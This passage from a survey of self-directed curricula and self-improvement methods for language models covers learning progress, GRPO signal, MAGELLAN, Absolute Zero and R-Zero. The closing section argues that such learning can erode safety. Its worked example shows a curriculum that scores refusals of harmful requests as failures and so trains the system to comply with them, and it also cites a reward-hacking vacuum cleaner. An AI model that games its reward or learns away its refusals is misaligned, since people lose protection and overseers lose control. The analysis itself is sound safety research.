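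Huang and colleagues limit bad test items by using only questions with a definite answer, which their generator can check by running code or searching the web. Their search explores both topics unlike any it has tried and small variations on questions the model has already failed. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's failures on five existing benchmarks formed two groups, while the failures found by the new search formed 11. Training models on the discovered failures helped, but the benefit peaked at about 150 to 200 examples and then shrank slightly, perhaps because the extra examples repeated the same few errors. Because the questions must have definite answers, the search can't find weaknesses in open-ended work such as writing or giving advice.

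*Discovering Novel LLM Experts via Task-Capability Coevolution* (Dai, Meinardus and colleagues, 2026), a direct successor to Automated Capability Discovery, builds the search into the development of new models. The method keeps one archive of tasks and another of small models. It creates new models by merging the weights of existing ones, and a scientist model makes tasks harder or easier depending on how many of the models solve them. Dai and colleagues measured the share of benchmark questions that at least one of eight selected models could answer. Changing the tasks along with the models raised this share by 3.6 percentage points over using a fixed set of invented tasks.

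The system discards any task that none of its models has solved. This probably helps to explain why reviewers judged 97.8% of a sample of 47 tasks correct, since a contradictory problem is unlikely to pass this filter. But the filter also removes sound tasks that are too hard for all the models, and with them the evidence of any weakness the models fully share. Dai and colleagues acknowledge that what the system can explore is also limited because the scientist doesn't change.

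## Deciding what is worth learning next

The weakest skill is often the wrong one to practise. Suppose the mathematics assistant fails every problem about cones and spheres because it still can't handle circles. Practising more cones and spheres would probably lead to more failures, while practising circles might help with all three, even though the assistant already scores higher on circles. The learner needs to know how much practice would change its success rate, which it can't work out from the current rate alone.

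### Five rules and five goals

A simple way to build a curriculum is to score every goal by a fixed rule and practise the goal with the highest score. Let p be the learner's current success rate on a goal, q its success rate some time earlier, and N the number of times it has tried the goal. The main rules are:

- lowest success: 1 − p
- intermediate difficulty: p(1 − p), which is largest when p is one half
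- novelty: 1/√N, which shrinks with every attempt
- expected information: uncertainty now − average uncertainty after one more attempt
- learning progress: p − q

The information a learner can expect from another attempt depends on what it is uncertain about. If it is estimating its own success rate, it can measure its uncertainty by the variance of that estimate. If the estimate is p after n attempts, one more attempt would reduce the variance by roughly p(1 − p)/(n + 1)².

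Suppose the assistant has the five goals below. The figures are invented, and predicting coin flips stands for any task that nobody can learn. Each success rate comes from 20 attempts, and bold marks the highest score under each rule.

| Goal | Success, earlier and now | Attempts so far | Lowest success | Intermediate difficulty | Novelty | Information (× 10,000) | Learning progress |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
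| Algebra | 0.95, 0.95 | 400 | 0.05 | 0.048 | 0.05 | 1.1 | 0 |
| Coin flips | 0.50, 0.50 | 200 | 0.50 | **0.250** | 0.07 | **5.7** | 0 |
| Circles | 0.20, 0.45 | 80 | 0.55 | 0.248 | 0.11 | 5.6 | **0.25** |
| Triangles | 0.80, 0.60 | 300 | 0.40 | 0.240 | 0.06 | 5.4 | −0.20 |
| Cones and spheres | 0, 0 | 40 | **1.00** | 0 | **0.16** | 0 | 0 |

Choosing by lowest success or by novelty would lead the assistant to practice cones and spheres, which it has never solved. Choosing by intermediate difficulty would lead it to coin flips, where practice is useless. Expected information also favors coin flips, but only because the calculation uses just the last 20 flips. If the assistant assumed that the coin never changes and used all 200, another flip would score 0.06 instead of 5.7, and circles would score highest. Even then, the score for circles would reflect how unsure the assistant is of its skill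 at them, not how much practice would improve it.

Learning progress ranks circles first and triangles last, even though the assistant is forgetting triangles. Many systems therefore use absolute learning progress, |p − q|, which counts a fall in success as much as a rise, as *Unsupervised Learning of Efficient Exploration* (2026) explains. If the assistant chose goals in proportion to this score, it would spend 56% of its practice on circles and 44% on triangles.

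### The noisy television

Some early curious agents earned reward for being surprised:

reward = (outcome − prediction)²

The reward is the agent's squared prediction error, as in the Brier score. For a well-calibrated learner it averages p(1 − p), where p is the probability of success, so it picks the same goal as the intermediate-difficulty rule. But the best possible prediction for a fair coin is 50%, so the agent earns 0.25 on every flip, however long it watches. *Beyond Noisy-TVs* (2025) describes the usual illustration, in which a curious agent finds a television showing static and keeps watching because it can't predict the next frame. For a language model, the television might be a faulty test that passes or fails its code at random.

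According to *How to Stay Curious while Avoiding Noisy TVs using Aleatoric Uncertainty Estimation* (2021), Schmidhuber's original version of curiosity used prediction error as the reward, and the first remedy was to reward a fall in the error instead. Schmidhuber's 1991 system with the confidence module uses this idea. His *Developmental Robotics, Optimal Artificial Curiosity, Creativity, Music, and the Fine Arts* (2006) compares it to babies and scientists, who lose interest in what they can already predict and in what they expect to stay unpredictable "despite some effort".

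Oudeyer, Kaplan and Hafner (2007), in *Intrinsic Motivation Systems for Autonomous Mental Development*, built the same idea into a method called Intelligent Adaptive Curiosity. It divides a robot's possible situations and movements into regions, and for each region it computes

learning progress = average prediction error earlier − average prediction error now

A region scores zero if its error is always low or always high. *The Playground Experiment*, by Oudeyer, Kaplan and colleagues, tested the method on a real robot, and the robot's activities became more complex over time without anyone programming their order.

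Other researchers kept prediction error as the reward but had the agent ignore anything its actions didn't affect. This stops the agent from getting stuck watching a television that shows random noise, but it fails if the agent has a remote control, because its button presses then produce the noise.

### What learning progress misses

Learning progress protects against the noisy television only as well as the learner can measure it, and luck affects the measurement. If each success rate is based on 20 attempts, the earlier and current rates for a fair coin would differ by about 0.13 on average. That is half the score for circles, and because the score uses the absolute value, these differences never cancel out. With 200 attempts per rate, the average difference would fall to 0.04, but the learner would be slower to notice real changes.

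The cones and spheres are a harder problem because they score zero, like the coin, even though the assistant could learn them by learning circles first. If it followed the rule strictly, it would never try them again, so it wouldn't notice when learning circles had made them learnable. The usual remedy is to choose some goals at random.

Another approach is to predict which goals will lead to further progress. *Anticipating the Consequences of Curriculum Decisions with Large Language Models* (October 2026) adds two estimates by a language model to the learning-progress score: how much training on a task would help with later ones, and whether direct practice on a task with a low score is likely to improve performance. The combined method made substantial progress on targets where using the learning-progress score alone led to little or none.

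It may also be possible to detect learning before the success rate changes. *Gradient-Momentum Coupling* (2026) looks for progress in changes to the model's weights instead of in its results. It treats every existing measure of progress, including its own, as a proxy for something researchers have not yet defined.

### Why half-solved tasks give the strongest signal

Intermediate difficulty did badly in the example, yet many systems that train language models, SwS among them, use some form of it. The reason is that GRPO and similar methods learn by comparing several attempts at the same problem. Bay and Yearick (2026), in *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number*, prove that if k of the G attempts in a group succeed, the GRPO update is

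update = (√(k(G − k))/G) × (average direction of the successes − average direction of the failures)

The "direction" of an attempt is the change in the weights that would make that attempt more likely. The first factor is the standard deviation of the rewards. In a group of eight attempts, it is 0 with no successes, 0.33 with one, 0.43 with two, 0.48 with three and 0.50 with four, then falls symmetrically to 0 with eight. The model therefore learns nothing from a problem that it always solves or always fails.

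The peak at one half is fairly flat, since two successes in eight give 87% of the maximum. Dr. GRPO, a variant that doesn't divide by the standard deviation, squares the first factor, so two successes give 75%. *Prompt replay* (2026) also derives a peak at one half for this kind of training, assuming that the rest of the update doesn't vary with the size of the first factor. *Prompts Live on an Arc* (2026) qualifies the rule for GRPO itself, using a scale that stretches out both ends of the range of success rates. On that scale, GRPO gets the same signal from every problem except those close to 0% or 100%, so avoiding the extremes matters more than hitting 50%.

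The probability that a group contains no contrast at all is

p^G + (1 − p)^G

A group of attempts at a problem gives the model no signal to learn from if they all succeed or all fail. For groups of eight, the chance of this is 0.8% when the model solves the problem half the time and 66% when it solves it 5% of the time. Once the success rate drops below about 8%, most groups of eight give no signal. Bay and Yearick calculated this chance for 215,608 mathematics problems that Llama 3.1 8B had attempted 64 times each. With groups of eight, 44% of the problems would give no signal. With groups of 64, 17% still would, partly because the model had solved 11% of the problems either every time or never. *SFT Overtraining Predicts Rank Inversion via Entropy Collapse Under RLVR* (2026) reports a training run in which, at the worst point, 85% of groups gave no signal.

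Larger groups make some hard problems useful for training, but they require more attempts. A problem that the model solves half the time needs 11 attempts to give 95% of its full signal, while one that it solves 5% of the time needs 69. DAPO, another variant, discards groups in which all attempts succeed or all fail, and draws new ones. In a simulation with 6,000 problems, it learned fastest but had to draw 3.5 times as many samples. The simulation represented each problem as a single adjustable number, so progress on one could not help with another, although it often would in a real model.

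A large update isn't necessarily useful. With the coin flips, about half the attempts succeed, so the first factor is as large as it can be. But luck is the only difference between the right guesses and the wrong ones. The updates point in random directions and cancel out on average, so the model's weights keep changing without its predictions getting any better.

### MAGELLAN: estimating progress on thousands of goals

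An agent with five goals can measure its progress by counting its successes on each. With 25,000 goals, testing each one just once after every 1,000 episodes of practice would take 25 test episodes for every practice episode. Using only practice results requires no extra episodes, but the record for a goal goes out of date whenever practice on a different goal changes the agent's ability on it. *MAGELLAN* (Gaven, Carta and colleagues, 2025) trains an estimator to predict the agent's ability where results are missing or out of date.

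1. The agent attempts a goal, and the environment reports success or failure.
2. The program adds the goal and the result to a store of the 5,000 most recent attempts.
3. The estimator reads a description of a goal and gives C(g), the probability that the agent will achieve it. Training fits these probabilities to the stored results, with a penalty of −ln C(g) for each success and −ln(1 − C(g)) for each failure. Recent results count for more.
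4. After each round of this training, the program saves the estimator's weights. It keeps the last 100 sets.
5. To score any goal, the program runs the estimator twice, with its newest weights and with the oldest saved ones:

   absolute learning progress = |C_new(g) − C_old(g)|

6. The program picks the next goal with a probability proportional to this score. At first it picks every goal at random instead, and the random share gradually falls to 20%.

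The estimator is a second version of the agent's language model, with separately trained additions. Because it represents similar goals in similar ways, it can detect progress on goals that the agent has never tried. If the agent has just learned to grow carrots, the estimator's new weights will probably also give a higher estimate for growing tomatoes than its old weights do, and that goal will move up the list.

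Gaven and colleagues tested the method in Little-Zoo, a small text-based world. Some goals only require the agent to pick something up. To grow a lion, the agent must water a seed, feed the plant to a baby herbivore such as a cow, and feed the grown cow to a baby lion. This takes at least 10 of the 15 actions allowed, and is impossible if the scene has no water. Of the 25,000 goals, 80% were impossible, 16% involved picking something up, 3.2% growing a plant, 0.7% growing a herbivore and 0.1% growing a carnivore. The agent had to find out for itself which goals were possible.

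All four baselines also used absolute learning progress. They differed in where the success rates came from and in whether experts had grouped the goals.

| Baseline | Source of the success rates | Measured for |
|---|---|---|
| Eval-ALP | Separate tests | Each goal |
| EK-Eval-ALP | Separate tests | Each expert-defined group |
| Online-ALP | Results of practice | Each goal |
| EK-Online-ALP | Results of practice | Each expert-defined group |

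The expert-defined groups gave the methods that used them a lot of information, because one of the five groups contained all the impossible goals. In a first comparison over 50,000 episodes, MAGELLAN estimated success rates about as accurately as those methods and needed no test episodes. Eval-ALP required too much computation to run, so Gaven and colleagues estimated how much it would need and counted its error as zero.

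The researchers then trained agents for 500,000 episodes, with eight runs per method, and compared MAGELLAN with Online-ALP, EK-Online-ALP and random choice. MAGELLAN was the only method without expert groups to reach 90% success in all four categories of possible goal. Online-ALP never mastered the carnivore category. EK-Online-ALP learned faster than MAGELLAN because its random exploration first picked a group and then a goal within it. As a result, only a fifth of that exploration went to impossible goals, compared with four-fifths of MAGELLAN's.

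On goals that the agents had not trained on, the average gap between estimated and actual success was 0.11 for MAGELLAN, 0.09 for EK-Online-ALP and 0.53 for Online-ALP, which estimates zero success for any untried goal. MAGELLAN's gap was 0.01 for picking things up but 0.30 for carnivores, where it overestimated how well the agent's skill would carry over to new scenes.

Gaven and colleagues also replaced all the goals partway through training. MAGELLAN kept up with EK-Online-ALP when this happened while the agent was still learning to grow carnivores, but EK-Online-ALP found new goals to work on sooner when no goal showed any progress. MAGELLAN's estimator had to keep learning how to represent the goals. When its underlying language model was left unchanged, the agent got no further than growing plants.

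Every baseline except random choice used learning progress, so these experiments compare ways of measuring it and don't show that it is a better guide than intermediate difficulty. Little-Zoo has no randomness, so it tests whether an agent can avoid impossible goals but not whether it can ignore a noisy television. The agent's language model had only 248 million parameters, and Gaven and colleagues advise against generalising the results to real-world learning.

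### What the 2026 theorems prove

*Learning to Reason with Curriculum I* (Rajaraman, Huang and colleagues, 2026) proves that a learner can greatly reduce the resources it needs for training by choosing which problems to study. In the paper's first setting, a checker marks final answers and a teacher writes full solutions, which takes much more effort. Ordinary fine-tuning has the teacher solve every training problem, whereas the paper's algorithm, AutoTune, has it solve only some of them.

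1. The teacher solves a small set of problems, and a first model trains on the solutions until it is right about three-quarters of the time.
2. The checker marks the models' answers to further problems, and the algorithm picks a sample that favours problems the models get wrong.
3. The teacher solves the sample, and another model trains on it.
4. After several rounds, the models vote, and the most common answer wins.

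This is a form of boosting, a technique from the 1990s for combining many weak predictors into a strong one. A problem's weight reflects how much one more correct vote would improve the chance of a correct majority. Suppose there will be five models and four have voted. If two of them got a problem right, it has full weight because the fifth vote will decide the majority, but if all four got it wrong, it has no weight because the majority is already wrong. By the last rounds, the rule is closer to choosing problems of intermediate difficulty than to choosing those with the lowest success rate.

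Ordinary fine-tuning needs about d/ε solutions from the teacher, where ε is the share of problems the learner may still get wrong and d measures how complex the set of possible models is. AutoTune needs about d solutions, multiplied by some power of log(1/ε) and other slowly growing terms. Going from 99% to 99.9% accuracy makes 1/ε ten times larger but log(1/ε) only one and a half times larger. AutoTune therefore needs fewer solutions from the teacher, but the checker must still mark about d/ε problems.

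The second setting has no teacher. The learner starts with a model that writes a fully correct solution to any given problem with a probability of at least 1/C, and the cost is the number of solutions it has to generate:

without a self-chosen curriculum: about d × C/ε

with one: about d × C + d/ε

Ignoring constants and logarithms, the costs are 1,000,000 and 11,000 when d is 10, C is 1,000 and ε is 1%.

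The proofs assume nothing about how hard the problems are, but they do require a perfect checker, a model in the set that is always right, and practice problems that are a random sample of the ones the learner will face. The results above also require models without randomness and problems with a single correct answer. For models that sample their answers, as language models do, Rajaraman and colleagues prove a weaker version of the first result, in which the combined model is right at least 60% of the time on all but a share ε of problems. In the setting without a teacher, the starting model must also have some chance of solving each problem. That excludes the cones and spheres, and the researchers write that on such problems their method "simply gives up".

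*Learning to Reason with Curriculum II* (Rajaraman, Huang and colleagues, 2026) addresses this case by letting the learner make its own easier problems. It covers long computations where one unknown rule updates a state at every step, as when someone moves the hand of a clock according to a list of numbers. Suppose the list divides into 20 blocks, and the starting model gets each block right half the time. It would get all 20 right about once in a million attempts, so almost every GRPO group would contain only failures.

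The learner can instead keep guessing where the hand stands after the first block until the checker accepts a guess, which takes two tries on average. The accepted position becomes the start of the second block, and repeating this process gives the learner 20 short problems with checked answers. It trains on those that its current models tend to fail, then chains the short solutions together. Errors add up along the chain, so to keep the total within 25%, each block may fail at most 1.25% of the time. Boosting reaches that accuracy with little computation. The total computation then depends on the starting model's chance of solving one block, which can be exponentially higher than its chance of solving the whole problem.

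In a related setting, a learner can ask a teacher to reveal the state at any single step of a problem, and each request counts equally. If the learner asks for full solutions to a problem with T steps, the number of requests it needs grows in proportion to T. If it divides the problem into √T blocks, the number can grow in proportion to √T, apart from slowly growing terms. When T is 10,000, √T is 100. By repeatedly dividing the blocks into smaller ones, the learner can reduce the number of requests until it grows more slowly than any positive power of T.

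These results apply only if the current state contains everything that matters for the remaining steps and the rule involves no randomness. Rajaraman and colleagues call these "fairly strong simplifications", since a language model can look back over its whole text. The setting without a teacher also needs a checker that can mark intermediate states, which long mathematical proofs seldom have. The methods in both papers choose problems using the checker's marks, never the learner's estimates of its own competence. The first paper leaves imperfect checkers as an open problem.

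## What goes wrong when the learner marks its own work

The proofs about curricula assume a checker that is always right. Most things a language model might practise have no such checker, and paying people to mark millions of answers is expensive. Some researchers therefore have the model write its own questions and get the answers from a cheaper source. Two methods from 2025, Absolute Zero and R-Zero, do this in different ways. According to *LongZero* (2026), researchers have since extended the idea to games and agents.

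### Absolute Zero: running code gives the answer

In *Absolute Zero*, Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2025) trained one model both as a proposer that writes tasks and as a solver that attempts them. Each task involves a short Python program, its input and its output. The solver has to predict the output, find an input that would produce a given output, or write a program that fits several examples.

1. The proposer sees a few earlier tasks and writes a different one, usually a program with an input.
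2. Python runs the program twice. The task is valid if the program works, avoids a list of risky packages and returns the same output both times. That output goes into the answer key.
3. The solver makes several attempts, and Python marks them.
4. If s is the share of attempts that succeed, the proposer earns

   reward = 1 − s, or 0 if s is exactly 0 or 1

The solver gets 1 point for a right answer and −0.5 for a wrong one. Either role loses a full point for badly formatted output. Reinforcement learning then updates the model in both roles, and the loop repeats.

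Zhao and colleagues gave Qwen2.5-7B-Coder only one example, a program that returns its input unchanged. Training raised the model's average score on coding and mathematics tests from 40.2% to 50.4%. The best earlier model of that size, trained on 57,000 human-selected problems, scored 48.6%. Qwen's mathematics score rose from 23.9% to 39.1%, although it practised only on code. Larger models gained more, with average scores rising 5.7 points at 3B, 10.2 at 7B and 13.2 at 14B. On tasks like the ones it practised, the 3B model seemed to level off after about 200 training steps, while the two larger models kept improving.

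Learning to choose tasks contributed only a small part of this improvement. In a test on the ordinary 7B model, the full method raised the score from 39.8% to 46.8%. Training the solver but not the proposer, which still wrote the tasks, raised it to 45.4%.

### R-Zero: a vote gives the answer

Running code can't settle most questions. *R-Zero* (Huang, Yu and colleagues, 2025) instead uses a vote among the model's own answers. It works in mathematics and starts with two copies of one model, a challenger and a solver.

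1. The challenger writes questions, and the solver answers each one ten times. The most common answer becomes the pseudo-label, and p is the share of answers that match it.
2. The challenger earns

   reward = 1 − 2|p − ½| − repetition penalty, but never less than 0

A question's penalty is the share of the batch made up of similar questions. An original question on which half the answers agree earns almost the full point. After five training steps, the challenger writes 8,000 new questions, and the program keeps those where three to seven of the ten answers match the pseudo-label. The solver then trains on these questions for 15 steps, earning 1 for each answer that matches the pseudo-label and 0 for any other.

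Nothing tests whether the pseudo-label is right. Three rounds still raised Qwen3-4B's mathematics average by 6.5 points and Qwen3-8B's by about five, but the 4B model then got worse. The table shows the 4B model's test scores and the share of its pseudo-labels that matched the answers of Gemini, a stronger model.

| Round | Mathematics average | Correct pseudo-labels |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 48.1% | 71.0% |
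| 2 | 48.4% | 56.2% |
| 3 | 49.1% | 48.8% |
| 4 | 46.5% | 42.2% |

A separate check, in which GPT-4o judged 200 questions per round, put label accuracy at 79%, 69% and 63% over the first three rounds. The two series differ by 14 points in round three, and the judges make mistakes too, so neither should be taken too literally. But accuracy does seem to decline. Wei and colleagues, using reference answers verified by people, found a fall from 83% to 65% over five rounds when they ran their own system without its error memory. Huang told VentureBeat that the decline is a fundamental problem for this kind of training.

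Some of the drop in label accuracy is due to harder questions. As marked by GPT-4o, the first-round solver got 59% of the first-round questions right but only 47% of the third-round ones. The third-round solver got 50.5% of the third-round questions right, so it had improved even though its labels had become less accurate.

Bad labels do not fully explain the later decline. A 0.6B model peaked after one round, with 71% of its labels correct, while the 4B model was still improving at 49%. Results were worse when Huang and colleagues used a single model to both write and answer the questions. Only 63% of its labels were correct in the first round and 33% in the third, and its scores fell from the second round onwards. They suspect that a model is overconfident when it marks answers to its own questions.

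### When the most common answer is wrong

Suppose the mathematics assistant gets a certain kind of circle problem right 30% of the time. In 60% of its attempts it uses the wrong formula and arrives at the same wrong answer, and in the other 10% it makes slips that lead to various other answers. If it takes a vote among ten answers, the common wrong answer wins about 81% of the time and the right one 11%, and the rest are ties. A bigger vote makes this worse, and with 100 answers the wrong one would win almost every time.

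What training then does can be worked out for a simplified case. Song, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Mind the Gap*, describe an idealised form of reinforcement learning that multiplies each answer's probability by e^(reward/β), where β controls how cautious the update is, and then rescales the probabilities to add up to 1. If β is such that a rewarded answer's probability doubles before rescaling, one round gives

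new share of the wrong answer = (2 × 0.6) / (2 × 0.6 + 0.3 + 0.1) = 75%

If the wrong answer keeps winning the vote, the next rounds go like this:

| Rounds of training | Wrong answer | Right answer | Other answers | R-Zero reward for asking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60% | 30% | 10% | 0.80 |
| 1 | 75% | 19% | 6% | 0.50 |
| 2 | 86% | 11% | 4% | 0.29 |
| 3 | 92% | 6% | 2% | 0.15 |

The last column leaves out the repetition penalty. An assistant that uses self-consistency as its competence estimate would now rate itself at 92% on problems it gets right 6% of the time. It would also stop practising them, because the challenger's reward for asking them keeps falling, and after the second round at least eight of ten answers usually agree, so R-Zero's filter discards the question as too easy.

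When the right answer starts as the most common one, the same arithmetic helps, raising it from 60% to 92%. This is probably why R-Zero improves at first. The vote is right on most early questions, and training makes the solver more consistent at things it could already mostly do.

Filtering out close votes doesn't solve the problem. DiagEvo's filter requires the leading answer to have at least 1.6 times the votes of the runner-up, and here it has twice as many, rising to four times as many after one round of training. In Wei and colleagues' measurements, adding the filter raised label accuracy in the fifth round only from 72% to 75%.

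### Goals dropped too early

A perfect checker would prevent all of this, but a learner that chooses its own goals can still be stuck with a wrong estimate of its success rate. Suppose the assistant can achieve some goal half the time. It has a one in eight chance (½ × ½ × ½) of failing three times in a row. If it does, and it drops every goal it rates at zero, it never tries this one again, so it never finds out that the estimate was wrong. With 80 such goals, it would lose about ten. If its true success rate on each goal were one in five, it would lose about half of them.

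Three failures are weak evidence, since they are compatible, at the usual 95% level, with any true success rate up to 63%. The errors from good and bad luck don't cancel out. After three lucky successes the assistant keeps practising, and its estimate falls to the true 50%, but after three unlucky failures it drops the goal, so its estimate stays at zero. The average estimate across all 80 goals therefore settles at about 44%, however long the assistant practises the 70 it kept.

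Absolute Zero has a milder version of this problem. The proposer gets no reward for a task that every attempt fails, just as it gets none for an impossible task. With eight attempts, a task the solver can do one time in five would have a 17% chance of looking impossible. But Zhao and colleagues store every valid task regardless of its reward, and the solver uses stored tasks to fill gaps in a batch. So a solvable task that looked impossible may be tried again, even though the proposer has learned to avoid writing others like it.

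Random retries, like MAGELLAN's, are the simplest repair. Another is an estimate that can't reach zero, such as

estimate = (successes + 1) / (attempts + 2)

After three failures this gives 20%, so a learner that picks goals in proportion to their estimates will eventually come back.

### When checking is easier than answering

A model can learn from its own marking if it is better at recognising right answers than at producing them. Song and colleagues call the difference the generation-verification gap:

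gap = accuracy of the answers the model accepts − accuracy of all its answers

The general version weights answers by score instead of accepting or rejecting them. In the circle problems, 30 of every 100 answers are right. If the assistant accepts 80% of the right answers and 40% of the wrong ones, it keeps 24 right and 28 wrong. Accuracy among the kept answers is 46%, up from 30%, so the gap is 16 points and training on them should help. If it accepts right and wrong answers equally often, the gap is zero. If it accepts only its most common answer, it keeps 60 answers that are all wrong, and the gap is −30 points.

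Song and colleagues show that the improvement from one round is at least the gap minus whatever the training step loses in copying the accepted answers. The answers must also vary, because if the model always gives the same answer, there is nothing to select from.

They measured the gap on two sets of mathematics problems, sampling 128 answers per problem and having each model judge its own. The smallest models, and Llama 2 7B, had no positive gap under nearly any method of judging, although they could solve some of the problems. Medium and large models had one when they reasoned before giving a score. As a share of the room left for improvement, the gap grew with the computation used to train the model. But when a model trained repeatedly on its own accepted answers, the gap fell to zero within a few rounds. Larger models didn't keep the gap for longer, and their answers became less varied.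 A model therefore seems able to improve only a limited amount by marking its own work, and it reaches that limit quickly.

Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre (2026), in *The Future of Facts*, studied the source of the gap for factual knowledge. They taught eight open models invented facts, such as that Hoibalbali cures Blue Striped Axzazari disease, and tested them after each pass through the training text. The models could confirm a fact before they could recall it. When training moved on to unrelated facts, recall collapsed while recognition declined more slowly. Self-checking could therefore help while a model can confirm a fact but not state it. The model can do neither when it has seen too little about the fact, and can do both once it has seen plenty. GPT 5.4 and Gemini 3 showed the same pattern on share prices and basketball scores from 2002 to 2024.

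A different problem arose when Davidson and colleagues replaced an answer in the training text. The models gave the new answer when asked, but they also kept confirming the old one. A learner that relied on such a model to mark its work could get full marks for out-of-date answers. The training loss, which developers normally watch, did not show where the gap between answering and confirming opened or closed.

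### Model collapse

Repeatedly training a model on its own output can also narrow what it produces, a process called model collapse. If a kind of question makes up 1% of the output, a sample of 100 has a 37% chance of containing none. A model that learned only from that sample would be unlikely to produce that kind of question again. Yu, Liang and colleagues (2025), in *Guided Self-Evolving LLMs with Minimal Human Supervision*, saw a similar narrowing in R-Zero. A measure of variety in the questions' wording fell from 35 to below 20 in the first 50 training steps. It rose again later, but mainly because the questions had become very long.

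People usually attribute collapse to throwing real data away. Keeping that data in the mix prevents the loss of variety because the rare cases keep coming back, but it doesn't help with the circle problems, where the pseudo-label on a new question can be wrong even if the old data is intact.

### What outside information repairs

A system can be called self-improving and still get outside help. In *Self-Improvement of Large Language Models*, Yang, Xerri and colleagues (2026) require only that the improvement loop run without continuing human correction, and they allow outside verifiers and teacher models. The practical question is how much of the problem each kind of help fixes.

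**Running code** prevents wrong answer keys for the tasks it covers, because the key is whatever the program returned. It works only for programs that return the same output every time. Absolute Zero tests for this by comparing two runs, which is a weak check because a program that printed the result of a coin flip would pass half the time.

**Documents** make it possible to check answers in subjects where code can't. In *SPICE* (Liu, Jin and colleagues, 2025), one model acts as both challenger and solver. The challenger sees a passage from a collection of 20,000 documents and writes a question whose answer is in it. The solver has to answer without seeing the passage. From a text about eclipses, an early challenger asked for the diameter of the Moon. A later one invented an alien moon and asked the solver to work out the distance to its star, with a figure from the text as the answer.

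The challenger's reward depends on the variance of the solver's results, s(1 − s), where s is again the share of right answers:

reward = exp(−(variance − 0.25)² / 0.02)

Liu and colleagues also tried the other two reward rules in their own system, using Qwen3-4B. R-Zero's rule counts how many answers match the most common one, so the count can't be zero.

| Reward rule | 0 of 8 right | 1 of 8 | 2 of 8 | 4 of 8 | 6 of 8 | 8 of 8 | Average test score |
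|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Absolute Zero | 0 | 0.88 | 0.75 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0 | 40.7% |
| R-Zero | – | 0.25 | 0.50 | 1 | 0.50 | 0 | 43.6% |
| SPICE | 0.04 | 0.37 | 0.82 | 1 | 0.82 | 0.04 | 44.9% |

Absolute Zero's rule, which gives the highest reward for tasks the solver almost always fails, performed worst. The choice of rule affected the score about as much as removing the documents, which lowered it from 43.9% to 40.7% in another comparison.

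When the complete methods were compared, SPICE raised Qwen3-4B from 35.8% to 44.9%, while Absolute Zero reached 40.7% and R-Zero 39.5%. SPICE's lead was smaller on Qwen3-8B, where it scored 48.7%, against 46.5% for Absolute Zero and 46.3% for R-Zero. The lead may be even smaller, because a comparison that Wei and colleagues reproduce, on a slightly different set of tests, has SPICE at 53.9% on the 8B model and R-Zero at 53.8%. Absolute Zero, which has reliable answer keys, is a point behind both. This result doesn't cleanly show the effect of the keys, because R-Zero practises mathematics, which most of the tests cover, while Absolute Zero practises code.

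Search engines can supply the documents too. *Dr. Zero* (2026) applies self-play to agents that answer questions by searching and reports that they match or beat agents trained on curated questions.

A fairly small number of human examples can steady the process. Yu and colleagues' method, R-Few, uses 1% or 5% of a set of 232,000 questions, or about 2,300 or 11,600. The challenger receives up to five of these each time it writes a question. The solver trains on both the human and the generated questions, with extra weight on the human ones.

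| | Qwen3-4B | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 41.9% | 49.9% |
| R-Zero | 48.2% | 53.7% |
| R-Few, 1% | 49.9% | 55.1% |
| R-Few, 5% | 50.7% | 56.7% |
| Ordinary training on all 232,000 | 54.3% | 56.0% |

The larger model did as well with a twentieth of the human data as with all of it, but the smaller one didn't. R-Few's questions also stayed steady in variety and length. But the answers to its generated questions still come from a vote, so the human examples can keep the questions sensible without correcting a mistake the solver makes most of the time.

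**Held-out tests**, which are questions with known answers that the system never trains on, show when to stop training, though they don't correct any labels. R-Zero's 4B model lost 2.6 points in its fourth round, and only tests with real answer keys revealed the drop. Even a small test can expose a shared wrong answer if it includes the right kind of question. Suppose the assistant estimates that it gets 60% of circle problems right, but it answers only six out of 20 correctly on a set with checked answers. If its estimate were accurate, the chance of a score that low would be below 1%.

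## The argument that self-chosen learning is unsafe

A held-out mathematics test can show that a system has stopped improving at mathematics. It can't show that the system now helps with requests it used to refuse, unless someone put such requests in the test. Perfect answer keys would not remove this problem. A learner could choose its practice well, learn everything it practised, and still become less safe. The case for expecting this has four premises:

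1. A self-directed learner selects whatever raises some measure of its capability.
2. That measure leaves out safety, or counts safe behaviour as a fault.
3. What the system learns changes its behaviour in situations that nobody tested.
4. The people overseeing the system can't follow its choices in time to correct them.

Even together, these points don't prove that the system will become less safe, since a change that ignores safety could happen to improve it. But developers have usually put a lot of work into making a model behave safely, so such a change is more likely to harm that behaviour than improve it.

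### What the learner selects for

Most of the methods that researchers have built so far, including SwS, R-Zero and MAGELLAN, do select by some measure of performance.

People wrote these rules and could have written others, but the system still chooses in the sense that they can't tell from the rules which tasks it will pick. *Open Questions in Creating Safe Open-ended AI* (Ecoffet, Clune and Lehman, 2020) compares the designer of such a system to someone who regulates an economy or allocates research funds. The designer sets the incentives and starting conditions but has only indirect influence over the results.

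Some systems look for novelty instead of capability, so the premise doesn't hold for them. Much the same argument still applies, because a measure of novelty doesn't include safety either.

### When a refusal counts as a failure

Ecoffet and colleagues separate what the designer wants (the ideal objective) from what the algorithm rewards (the explicit incentives). The ideal objective nearly always includes safety, if only implicitly, because nobody wants to solve a problem by causing harm, but the explicit incentives include safety only if someone adds it. In one example, a robot vacuum cleaner is rewarded for collecting dirt, so it could puncture its own bag and collect the same dirt forever.

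In self-directed learning, a gap like this can also distort the curriculum. Suppose a system receives 90 ordinary requests and 10 harmful ones. It fails 10 of the ordinary requests and refuses all the harmful ones, as its developers intended. The scoring program, however, checks only whether the system did what the request asked. The failure rate is then 10/90, or 11%, for ordinary requests and 100% for harmful ones. If the system shares out its practice by failure rate, as SwS does among mathematics topics, the harmful requests get

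1 / (1 + 0.11) = 90%

of the practice. The system would spend nine-tenths of its training learning to comply with requests it was right to refuse. Sharing practice by the number of failures would still send half of it there, since each group has 10.

Scoring each response by whether it suited the request prevents this. Refusing a harmful request then counts as a success, but refusing an ordinary one still counts as a failure. If every refusal counted as a success, a system could get full marks by refusing everything.

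Leaving harmful requests out of the score would also stop the system from practising compliance with them, but it would not protect against safety erosion, a fall in refusals or other safe behaviour after further learning. Suppose that, as a side effect of later training, the system now complies with three of the 10 harmful requests. It still fails 10 of the 90 ordinary ones, so its score does not change.

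| How a refused harmful request scores | Practice on harmful requests at first | After the side effect | What that practice teaches |
|---|---|---|---|
| As a failure | 90% | 86% | Complying |
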